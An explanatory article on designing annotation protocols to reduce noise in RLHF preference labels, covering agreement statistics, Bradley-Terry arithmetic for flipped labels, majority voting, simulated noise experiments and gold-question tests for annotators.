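# Annotation protocol design for reducing noise in preference labels

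## Preference labels, and what counts as noise in them

A preference label is a person's judgment that one AI response to a prompt is better than another, and sometimes how much better. Companies that build chat assistants collect these labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model towards the responses people prefer. The annotators who give the labels are usually contractors or the staff of data vendors. They judge responses to prompts that strangers wrote, and two annotators will often disagree about the same pair. An annotation protocol is the set of rules they work under. One of its main purposes is to make the labels less noisy, which requires defining noise, since two annotators can disagree without either making a mistake.

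Human labels play a smaller part in training assistants than they did when ChatGPT appeared. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current edition September 2026), a textbook, describes RLHF as one of several training stages and reports that preference labels from AI models do about as well as human ones in academic work. The leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

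### From one prompt to a trained assistant

MultiPref is a public dataset of about 10,000 response pairs, each labeled by four annotators. Each annotator reads both responses and chooses the better one or a tie, and this choice is the label. Annotators also mark whether the better response is significantly or only slightly better. One prompt asks, "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" The first response goes through a numbered list of considerations in 356 words, while the second says in 53 words that it depends on the person. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives this pair as an example of one that split the annotators.

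*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual way to train an assistant with preference labels. The researchers used it for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. They first trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate answers that annotators had written. Next they showed annotators between four and nine responses to the same prompt, asked for a ranking, and split each ranking into pairs (four responses give six pairs, nine give 36). They used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single score for a response. Finally, the assistant answered about 31,000 further prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the assistant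 towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

The annotator with the necklace question influences the assistant only through the reward model. Her choice, even if mistaken, slightly shifts the reward model's scores, and the reward model then scores many responses that no person will read. If short answers win often enough in pairs like this one, the assistant starts giving short answers.

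### The Bradley-Terry model

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, s(A) and s(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives the short necklace answer 1.8 and the long one 0.7. The difference is 1.1, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and 1/1.33 is 0.75, so the model predicts that three in four annotators will pick the short answer. Scores of 101.8 and 100.7 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applies the formula to short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and compares it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference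 between two players' ratings predicts who wins.

Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to it. In the example, the penalty is 0.29 if the annotator picks the short answer and 1.39 if she picks the long one, so the less probable label changes the scores more.

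The formula allows for annotators sometimes choosing the lower-scoring response, but it doesn't explain why they do. The one annotator in four who picks the long answer may have clicked the wrong button, or she may like detail, and the training treats both as chance. The predicted probability of such choices also falls quickly as the gap between the scores widens. At a difference of 6, the lower-scoring response should win only about once in 400 comparisons. People make mistakes more often than that, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which gives the worse clip at least a 5% chance of winning however bad it is.

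Reward models also tend to lose information about disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with the majority's choice as the label and once with every annotator's label. In both cases, the models favored one response about as decisively when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

### Noise and genuine disagreement

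Label noise is the difference between a label and either a known right answer or the label the same annotator would give after careful thought under the same instructions. Annotators genuinely disagree when their labels still differ after each has understood the task and judged carefully. By these definitions, the vote for the long necklace answer is noise only if the annotator would take it back on a second look.

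Carelessness is the simplest source of noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined annotators' ratings of single responses from 0 to 100, rather than choices between two responses. One annotator twice rated the same useless response, which just repeated the user's prompt word for word. She gave it 1 one time and 47 the other, probably because she didn't read it properly when she gave it 47.

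A careful annotator can still lack the knowledge needed to judge a response. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, and one of the responses offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers, not generators. Someone who never studied number theory could prefer that response every time she read it. Asking her to reflect won't expose the mistake, so the definition of noise also needs its second half, which covers labels that contradict a known right answer.

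Unclear instructions produce a different sort of error. If annotators are told only to choose the more "helpful" response, one may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on. Ghafouri and colleagues, who give this example, point out that these annotators are answering three different questions. Much of the resulting disagreement would go away if the instructions defined "helpful".

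Annotators also sometimes give the same reply different scores on different occasions. One annotator in the same data rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, and gave it 10, 50 and 100, though the exchange contains hardly anything to have a preference about. Another gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer offers more to judge, and her score seems to have depended on whether it struck her that day as balanced or evasive.

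The necklace question is a fair example of genuine disagreement. Some people want the considerations laid out and others want two sentences, and neither group has misread anything. Researchers in language processing call this human label variation. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that datasets should preserve it for its own sake. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that the rule for combining such labels determines which interpretations the system is trained on.

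Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in over 30% of the examples in their two datasets, and judged that over 75% of the disagreements had to do with things like length, complexity or a vague prompt. Xu and colleagues conclude that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than a quarter of the cases, which seems to be more than the evidence supports. The causes overlap (in each dataset their shares add up to about 160%), and the category labeled "errors" refers to errors in the responses, not to slips by annotators. Zhang and colleagues also worked out the causes by reading the pairs themselves, without asking the annotators to judge again, so a pair that differs in length could still carry a label that came from a misclick. Their study does establish that most contested pairs contain something reasonable people could disagree about.

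Going back to the annotators is a better test, and this has been done for a related task. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats each label as the product of a shared meaning, the annotator's own stable interpretation, the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lasting tendencies (such as expertise or strictness) and momentary lapses. The paper applies this model to 500 items from an inference task, in which four annotators had decided whether one sentence follows from another and explained why. Two months later, the same annotators returned to judge all the labels and explanations, without knowing whose they were.

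When Chew and colleagues counted a label as wrong if it departed from the consensus, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error. The odds ratio fell to 0.68 when they counted a label as wrong only if its own annotator later rejected it, so ambiguous items no longer came out worse. Most of the remaining differences were between annotators, some of whom rejected their own labels far more often than others. The ninefold figure is partly a product of the method, since the researchers identified the ambiguous items from the same annotations, and the study examined inference labels rather than preference labels. Even so, a project that treats every departure from the majority as an error is likely to blame its annotators for ambiguity in the items.

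This method can't distinguish a consistent misreading of the question from a real preference. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will stand by her labels two months later, and so will an annotator with a settled taste for long answers. Telling them apart requires finding out how each one understood the question.

### What a protocol can hope to reduce

Xu and colleagues count sloppiness, misread instructions and interface faults as errors, which better training, clearer guidelines and a better interface can often reduce. They argue that a protocol neither can nor should remove variation that comes from real ambiguity or from people's differing views. This distinction works well enough for most of the sources above. A project can use checks to catch careless annotators, hire people who know number theory to judge number theory, and rewrite a guideline that says only "helpful".

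Guidelines and training can steady some unstable judgments but not others. Guidelines that say whether a neutral answer to a contested question counts as balanced or evasive would probably steady the scores for the Kanye West question. Training won't give annotators a considered view on "Hello", so it makes more sense to let them decline to judge it. Christiano and colleagues let annotators call two clips equally good or say that they could not compare them, and left the incomparable pairs out of the training data. Stricter screening for attention also has limits, since Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among annotators who had passed attention checks.

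A protocol can only hide genuine disagreement or settle it with a rule. If the guidelines say to prefer the shorter of two equally accurate answers, the split over the necklace disappears and agreement rises, but no annotator has become more accurate. The project has chosen brevity on its users' behalf. That may be sensible, since an assistant has to answer at some length, but it is a decision about how the assistant should behave and shouldn't count as a reduction in noise.

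### Measures of agreement

Researchers can't directly observe an annotator's careful reflection, so most studies measure agreement instead. Percent agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% for the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data. Percent agreement is simple to understand but easy to overrate, because two people who chose between responses by flipping coins would agree half the time.

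Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label,

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs:

| | Annotator 2 picks A | Annotator 2 picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 picks A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
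| Annotator 1 picks B | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 80 of the 100 pairs, so observed agreement, p_o, is 0.80. Each picks A half the time, so by chance they would both pick A in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of cases and both pick B in another 0.25. Chance agreement, p_e, is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Now suppose that both prefer A most of the time:

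| | Annotator 2 picks A | Annotator 2 picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 picks A | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Annotator 1 picks B | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They still agree on 80 pairs, but two people who each pick A 85% of the time would often agree by chance. The expected chance agreement, p_e, is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, so kappa drops to 0.055/0.255, or about 0.22.

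This matters for preference labels because kappa depends on how they are coded. The second table could arise if A always stood for the response of a newer, better model. If the project instead placed the two responses on the left and right of the screen at random and recorded "left" or "right", the same judgments would on average produce the first table. Kappa would rise from 0.22 to 0.60 without any annotator changing her mind. Comparing kappas between projects means little unless both coded their labels in the same way.

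Plain kappa also treats all disagreements alike. That is a poor fit for ordered answers, such as a five-point score or a preference with a strength. As *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) explains, a label one step away usually reflects a minor dispute about a boundary, while a distant one suggests that somebody misunderstood the item or the task. Weighted kappa gives larger differences a larger penalty, and in the quadratic version the penalty is the square of the distance:

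weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

Suppose two annotators label 100 pairs on a three-step scale (A better, tie, B better). Each uses the three labels 35, 30 and 35 times, and they agree on 80 pairs. Plain kappa is 0.70 regardless of which labels the 20 disagreements are between. Quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.86 if they are all between a tie and a preference, but 0.43 if they are all between "A better" and "B better".

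Agreement on real preference data is low. Zhang and colleagues report a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 and the preference is the difference between the scores. Because the two projects collected answers in different forms, the gap between these kappas is weak evidence about which had the better annotators. Agreement is not much higher on the inference dataset that Chew and colleagues used, for which *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports plain kappas of 0.31 to 0.41 between pairs of annotators.

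Test-retest consistency is how often an annotator gives the same label to the same item at a later time, ideally after she has forgotten her first answer. Because her tastes are the same both times, it is a closer measure of noise, as defined above, than agreement between two people. However, an annotator who departs from her settled view on one pair in ten, at random and independently each time, will repeat her label on only 82% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Her answers therefore change on 18% of pairs, nearly double the 10% rate at which she slips.

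### Reliability and validity

All these measures concern reliability, the consistency of labels between annotators or over time. They don't measure validity, which is whether the labels capture what the project wanted to know. Two annotators who know no number theory might label a hundred questions like the one about generators by choosing whichever response sounds more confident. Their percent agreement would be 100 and their kappa would be 1, and both would give the same answers next month. But their labels would be wrong whenever the more confident response was the wrong one. Hiring eight more annotators like them and taking the majority vote would not correct those labels.

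Mistakes shared by a whole group of annotators are common enough to worry about. Lambert lists several biases in preference data, including favoring long responses, flattery and whatever comes at the start of a response. A bias common to all the annotators makes them agree more. Ouyang and colleagues note that their annotators were not the users who wrote the prompts and could only guess what those users wanted. Annotators in that position can agree on a wrong guess.

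In the same project, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of annotators who had not taken the screening test. These annotators agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. They may have judged better or just had more habits in common, and we can't tell which from the agreement rates. Low agreement is also ambiguous, since on the necklace question it may just mean that people want different things. Showing that a protocol reduces noise therefore requires evidence besides agreement, such as accuracy on items with a trusted answer.

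Studies of annotation protocols concern five design choices. The first is whether the labelers are crowd workers hired through an online platform, contractors who have passed a test, or experts in the subject. The second is how to train them, both through practice before the work begins and through feedback during it. The third is what instructions to give them, which range from the one or two sentences that Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors to long documents full of corner cases. The fourth is how to check their work, for instance with gold questions (items with a trusted answer, mixed in among the rest) or by having a second person judge the same pair. The fifth is whether labelers simply choose between two responses, also rate how strongly they prefer one, or give separate scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity.

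## What theory and simulated errors show about the cost of noise

Screening annotators, training them and checking their work all cost money, and how much a project should spend depends on how much harm wrong labels do. Calculations with the Bradley-Terry model give a partial estimate of that harm. Researchers have also tested the effect of wrong labels directly, by reversing some of the labels in a preference dataset and training a model on the result.

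### Random flips in the Bradley-Terry model

Suppose careful annotators would prefer response A to response B with probability p, and accidents such as misclicks reverse a share e of all labels, whatever the pair. A label for A then comes either from a preference for A that nothing reversed or from a reversed preference for B:

observed rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If p is 0.80 and e is 0.20, the observed rate is 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.68. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. The true gap is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, but the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75, a little over half as large.

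Rearranging the formula gives observed rate − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5), so the response that careful annotators favor still wins most comparisons as long as e is below 0.5. But random flips shrink its margin, and a smaller margin takes more labels to detect. Distinguishing a 68% preference from an even split takes nearly four times as many labels as distinguishing an 80% preference from one. At e = 0.5 every pair splits evenly, and no number of labels can reveal the preference.

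Label noise shrinks large reward gaps the most. With e at 0.20, even a perfect answer loses about 20% of its recorded comparisons with a useless one. If careful annotators would pick A 99% of the time, the learned gap is 1.35 instead of 4.60, so the reward model scores a terrible answer as only moderately worse than a good one. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers is the same formula with e = 0.05.

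A team that knew e could undo the shrinkage by calculating (0.68 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.80. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of this correction for training. The penalty for each label becomes (1 − e) times the usual penalty, minus e times the penalty for the opposite label, all divided by 1 − 2e. As e nears 0.5, the division magnifies chance variation in the data.

It is hard to estimate e. Random flips turn an 80–20 split into a 68–32 split, but careful annotators produce the same split when about a third of them really prefer B. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between the two responses' scores. The reward model's scores therefore look the same in both cases.

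### What agreement implies about accuracy

For questions that have a right answer, agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of the error rate. Suppose two annotators are each right with probability a and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

For annotators who do better than chance, the solution is a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))/2. Ouyang and colleagues reported about 73% agreement among the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data. This gives a = (1 + √0.46)/2 ≈ 0.84, so on these assumptions roughly 16% of their labels were wrong.

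The true error rate could easily be higher. Suppose everyone labels 46% of the pairs correctly because they are easy, and guesses on the other 54%. Two annotators will agree on all the easy pairs and half the hard ones, which is again 73% of the total, but each will be wrong on 27% of the pairs. Shared biases also hide errors. Genuine disagreement makes the estimate too high, because it lowers agreement on pairs where nobody is wrong.

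### Majority votes and shared errors

A common remedy is to have several annotators judge each pair and keep the majority's choice. If each is wrong 25% of the time, independently, then a majority of three is wrong when all three err or exactly two do:

0.25³ + 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 = 0.156

The same calculation gives an error rate of 10.4% for five votes and 7.1% for seven. Going from one vote to three removes about nine percentage points of error, and going from three to five removes about five more. The HelpSteer2 project used three to five annotators.

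Voting only removes errors that annotators make separately, so it leaves shared biases such as the one towards long responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists another, a preference for fluent wrong answers. Suppose that for reasons like these every annotator picks the wrong response on 10% of the pairs, and that each errs independently on one in six of the rest. Each annotator is still wrong 25% of the time overall, but extra votes now help less:

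| Votes per pair | Wrong labels, all errors independent | Wrong labels, shared errors on 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Very many | 0% | 10.0% |

Majority voting increases the error rate on some pairs. If a pair is so misleading that each annotator has a 60% chance of getting it wrong, a majority of five gets it wrong 68% of the time. The textbook recommends fact-checking and expert labels for fluent wrong answers, which improve what annotators know rather than adding more annotators.

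### Weighting annotators by estimated accuracy

A majority vote also counts a careless annotator's label as much as a careful one's. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for weighting annotators by their estimated accuracy when the right answers are unknown. It starts with the majority's choice on each item as a provisional answer. It scores each annotator against these answers, works out new answers that give higher-scoring annotators more weight, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing.

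In the simplest case, with two answers that are equally likely beforehand, an annotator with accuracy a gets the weight ln(a/(1 − a)), which is 2.20 at 90% accuracy and 0.41 at 60%. If two 60% annotators choose A and a 90% annotator chooses B, the weighted vote goes to B, with odds of 4 to 1 in its favor. A simple majority of the three would be right 79% of the time, less often than the 90% annotator alone. The full method estimates separate error rates for each correct answer, so it can also detect an annotator who does well when the better response is on the left of the screen and badly when it is on the right.

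The method can estimate accuracy without an answer key because accurate annotators agree with other people more often. If errors are independent, two annotators with accuracies a₁ and a₂ satisfy

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

In the example, the 90% annotator agrees with each of the others on 58% of the pairs, and the others agree with each other on 52%. These three agreement rates are enough to work out all three accuracies if everyone beats chance. With two annotators there is only one rate, which is enough only if they are equally accurate. Like voting, the method fails when annotators share errors. If most annotators prefer fluent wrong answers, the one who checks the facts will agree with them less often, and the method will give her a lower weight.

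The same idea works inside a Bradley-Terry model. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) describes Crowd-BT, a 2013 method that amounts to the flip formula with a separate error rate for each annotator.

### More votes or more pairs

A project with a budget for 30,000 labels could collect one vote on each of 30,000 pairs or three votes on each of 10,000. Errors at rate e multiply the signal in a label by 1 − 2e, so the number of labels needed to learn a faint pattern grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)². With a 25% error rate, 30,000 single votes are worth about 30,000 × (1 − 2 × 0.25)² = 7,500 error-free labels. The 10,000 majority votes have a 15.6% error rate and are worth about 10,000 × (1 − 2 × 0.156)² ≈ 4,700.

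If new pairs are free, a project that only wants to train a model should label more pairs once each, because training averages out random errors across similar pairs. But new pairs cost money, particularly when experts write the prompts. By the same rough measure, three votes per pair are better value once preparing a pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a single label.

With only one vote per pair, it is also hard to tell which labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues consider someone who knows the true score gap d between two responses and must decide whether an error reversed their single label, given a 50% chance that it did. Even the best guess is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), which is 20% for a gap of 1.39. They also show that finding every reversed label in a dataset of n pairs requires gaps of about ln(n), or 9.2 for 10,000 pairs. At that gap, careful annotators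 would choose the worse response about once in 10,000 comparisons, and few real pairs have gaps that large.

Repeated votes are therefore worth paying for in a test set, where each label has to be right, and for measuring annotators. Labeling most pairs once and a random sample several times would serve both purposes reasonably well.

### Experiments that add random errors

Most of the experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on preference labels without a separate reward model. In DPO, a response's score is a constant times the logarithm of a ratio: the assistant's current probability of writing the response divided by its probability before DPO training. DPO fits the Bradley-Terry model to these scores, so the arithmetic for flipped labels still applies.

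Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran the best-known of these studies, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, with models that are small and old by current standards. To have a right answer for every comparison, they trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on human labels and treated its scores as the truth. A model with 770 million parameters then wrote eight responses to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. The prompts came from two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and continuing conversations as a helpful assistant. They made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong, trained the smaller model with DPO, and counted how often its new responses outscored the original model's.

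When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each further 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong but did harm at 50%. This fits the arithmetic, in which the order of the responses does not change until e gets close to 0.5. People tend to repeat the larger figure. For example, *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites Gao and colleagues for a 30% loss from 10% more flips, without adding that this applies only near the top of the noise range.

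Gao and colleagues also tried to limit the damage with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, but this did not generally help. Discarding pairs with similar scores helped when the errors were concentrated on those pairs, even though it removed more than half the data. It did not help when labels were flipped at random. The filter used the large model's scores, which defined the correct labels in the experiment, and a real project has no equally reliable scores to use.

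Luo and colleagues randomly flipped some of the labels in about 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by a language model. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the altered data and compared it with the same model trained on the original labels. Its win rate was 45.9% with 10% of the labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%, where 50% would mean no harm. As in the 2024 study, each further increase in the flip rate did more harm than the last. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports four sets of results for DPO in which raising the flip rate from 0% to 40% lowered the win rate against the starting model by 16 to 19 points.

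Separately trained reward models also tolerate random noise fairly well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7% with half, 72.2% with three quarters and 53.2% with all of them. Because a random label is correct about half the time, replacing half the labels makes only about a quarter of them wrong. As replacement rose from 25% to 75%, accuracy fell more on the hard conversational pairs (from 67.8% to 54.8%) than on the easy ones (from 93.0% to 87.2%).

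### Repairing noisy labels in training

Some methods change the training instead of the labels. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the partly trained model to estimate whether each label is correct, reversed or a forced choice between equals, and adjusts the label's effect accordingly. Luo and colleagues' method works on a similar principle. In their experiment, both methods beat ordinary training on clean labels, with average win rates of about 54% across flip rates from 10% to 30%. Taken at face value, this result would suggest that careful annotation isn't worth the money.

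However, Luo and colleagues found that PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance would predict. Their own method marked about 30% of the flipped labels as suspect, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. Both methods also slightly beat ordinary DPO on data with no flipped labels. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from something other than finding the wrong labels, so it is weak evidence that software can replace better annotation.

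Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose two responses had equal scores. As the share of ties rose, PLC-DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. Treating ties as real preferences appears to hurt ordinary DPO, which is a reason to let annotators record ties.

### Systematic errors

Real annotators make errors at different rates on different items. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give each item its own error probability and expect it to be higher for complex or ambiguous prompts. This variation does little lasting harm if the error rate stays below 0.5 and doesn't depend on the features of the better response. Errors that favor a particular kind of response are more harmful.

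Suppose annotators make no mistakes when the better response is longer, but reverse 40% of their labels when it is shorter. If the two cases are equally common, the overall flip rate is 20%, the same as in the first example. With p at 0.80, the better response wins 80% of the time when it is longer and 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 56% of the time when it is shorter. The corresponding score gaps are 1.39 and 0.24. A reward model can fit both by adding 0.81 to the better response's score and 0.57 to the longer response's score.

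Random flips at the same overall rate would have produced a gap of 0.75 for quality and no gap for length. Collecting more labels reduces the uncertainty about the 0.57 gap for length but does not move that gap towards zero. An assistant trained on these scores will learn to write longer answers, even though careful annotators did not prefer them.

Luo and colleagues found a similar difference in a simulation where a known set of weights on numerical features determined the true preferences. They measured the angle between the true weights and the learned ones, which was about 9 degrees with correct labels. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the angle was about 22 degrees with random flips and 34 degrees when the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. Correcting for the overall flip rate left the two larger angles almost unchanged.

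Gao and colleagues, on the other hand, concluded that the rate of noise mattered but its type did not. They compared random flips, flips that are more likely when the scores are close, and errors from adding random amounts to each score. None of these favors a particular kind of answer, such as long ones, so all three tend to average out. The finding doesn't extend to annotators who share a bias.

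Xu, Ye and colleagues made the errors depend on the item. They used a formula with randomly chosen weights to estimate how error-prone each comparison was, based on features such as the lengths of the responses, and reversed the labels it rated most error-prone. They then trained a model with one billion parameters using DPO. The table gives its accuracy at ranking test pairs with clean labels, and its win rate against the starting model:

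| Dataset and measure | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, accuracy | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| UltraFeedback, win rate | 67.0 | 60.1 | 56.4 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| HH_Golden, accuracy | 98.9 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
| HH_Golden, win rate | 87.0 | 34.1 | 30.0 | 21.1 | 26.9 |

Label errors affected the ranking of pairs and the quality of the model's own answers differently on the two datasets. On HH_Golden, where the better response is usually obvious, flipping 10% of the labels barely affected the ranking but ruined the answers. On UltraFeedback, ranking fell almost to chance while the answers ended up about as good as before. The step from 0% to 10% on UltraFeedback also changed the dataset, since the researchers removed close pairs before adding flips. These results therefore don't establish a fixed amount of harm per wrong label. The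 study also has no runs with random flips at the same rates, so it can't show how much of the damage came from the errors being systematic.

The correction that Xu, Ye and colleagues propose kept accuracy on UltraFeedback at 70.8% with 40% of the labels flipped. It assumes that the chance of an error follows the same general kind of formula they used to create the errors. They made the test somewhat harder by letting the correction use only response lengths, but human mistakes may not follow any formula of that kind.

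### What simulated errors leave out

All of these experiments begin with labels that the researchers treat as correct. If a fifth of those labels were already wrong at random, flipping a random fifth of all the labels would bring the error rate to 32%, since the factors 1 − 2e multiply (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 = 1 − 2 × 0.32). The 0% columns therefore show results with no added noise, and the experiments don't measure the benefit of removing noise already present. Nobody knows how much noise that is, and Pan and colleagues' automated estimates for five public datasets range from 1% to 48%.

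The judges in these studies are also models. Gao and colleagues used a single reward model both to define the right answers and to grade the results, and Luo and colleagues graded theirs with another reward model. If a judge gives longer answers higher scores, an assistant that learns to write longer answers will appear to have improved.

Simulations also reverse each label separately, while real mistakes come in clusters, from one careless annotator or from a whole team that misread the same guideline. Because simulations involve no annotators, they can't show whether a stricter entrance test, a clearer guideline or more time per pair would have prevented those mistakes, so projects need experiments with people to find out.

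## Gold questions: statistical theory and tests

A project already knows the answers to its gold questions, so it can use them to measure some of its annotators' mistakes directly. An annotator's score on them estimates her accuracy on ordinary pairs. The quality of the estimate depends on how many gold questions she answers and how closely they resemble the ordinary pairs.

### From a trusted answer to a decision

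Researchers or senior annotators can write the trusted answers. Alternatively, several reliable annotators can judge the same pairs, and the project keeps the pairs they agree on. The gold questions appear at random positions, in the same layout as ordinary pairs. The project has to replace them from time to time, because annotators who compare notes will learn to recognize them.

When an annotator gets a gold question wrong, the project can explain the mistake immediately. This teaches her something but reveals that the question was gold, so the project can't use it to score her again. A low score over many gold questions may lead to retraining or removal, and the project then has to decide what to do with her earlier labels. If one item in ten is gold and she fails after 20 gold questions, she has already labeled 180 ordinary pairs. The project can discard those labels, have someone else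 redo them, or keep the ones from periods when her score was good.

### Scale AI's benchmark tasks

In an early example, the data-labeling company Scale AI relied heavily on gold questions, which it called benchmark tasks, when it collected preferences for OpenAI's work on fine-tuning GPT-2. Annotators chose which continuation of a text was, for instance, the most positive or the most descriptive. OpenAI trained the model as the labels came in, and needed about 5,000 labels an hour, each in under 30 minutes. Scale AI therefore didn't have time for its normal checks, which were to have several people work on each task and to hold back finished batches until it knew more about who had done them.

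Scale AI's staff had usually written benchmarks by hand. For this project, an automated system sent a small share of OpenAI's tasks to several of the most trusted annotators, and made a task a benchmark if nearly all of them chose the same answer. Other annotators could start only when there were enough benchmarks. At first they saw benchmarks at a fixed rate, so Scale AI was slow to notice when someone's work got worse. It later changed the system to show an annotator more benchmarks as soon as there were signs that their work was getting worse.

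The check failed on a project that asked for the most descriptive of four continuations. The right answer was so often the longest that annotators could stay above the pass mark by choosing the longest every time. The average time per task began to fall. Scale AI added benchmarks on which the longest option was wrong. If the longest option is right on 85 of 100 benchmarks, this shortcut scores 85%, but adding 70 benchmarks on which it is wrong lowers its score to 50%.

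Staff also reviewed annotators whose scores were close to the cutoff, looking for good annotators the system had removed and bad ones it had kept. Scale AI doesn't report how many they found, so its account is better evidence of how such a system can go wrong than of how much noise it removes.

### Error rates and the number of questions

A gold-question check is a statistical test that can fail an accurate annotator or pass an inaccurate one. Suppose the pass mark is 70% and each answer is right or wrong independently. With 20 questions, an annotator who is 80% accurate passes about 91% of the time, and one who is 60% accurate passes about 25% of the time. With 80 questions, these pass rates are about 99% and 4%.

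The shorter test looks tolerable until we consider how many annotators of each kind there are. Suppose a project has 900 annotators who are 80% accurate and 100 who are 60% accurate:

| Test | 80% annotators removed (of 900) | 60% annotators removed (of 100) | Gold answers paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 questions | 78 | 75 | 20,000 |
| 80 questions | 10 | 96 | 80,000 |
| 20 questions, then 80 new ones for those who fail | 1 | 72 | about 32,000 |

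With the 20-question test, more than half of the people the project removes are good annotators. The 80-question test is much more accurate but takes four times as many answers, none of which gives the project a new label. It is also slow, since an annotator who sees one gold question in every 20 items has to work through 1,600 items to finish it. Giving more questions only to those who fail the short test avoids most of the extra questions and keeps nearly all the good annotators, but it also keeps 28 of the 100 poor ones. Scale AI similarly shows annotators more benchmarks after a suspected dip in quality.

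Repeating a short test makes unfair removals more common. If a project gives a fresh 20-question test every week and removes anyone who fails, an annotator with 80% accuracy has about a 60% chance of being removed within ten weeks. Combining each annotator's results over several weeks avoids this, but a sudden decline then takes longer to detect.

Mistakes in the trusted answers also make accurate annotators more likely to fail. If two of the 20 answers are wrong, the chance of passing for the annotator with 80% accuracy falls from 91% to about 77%.

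### Pairs without a right answer

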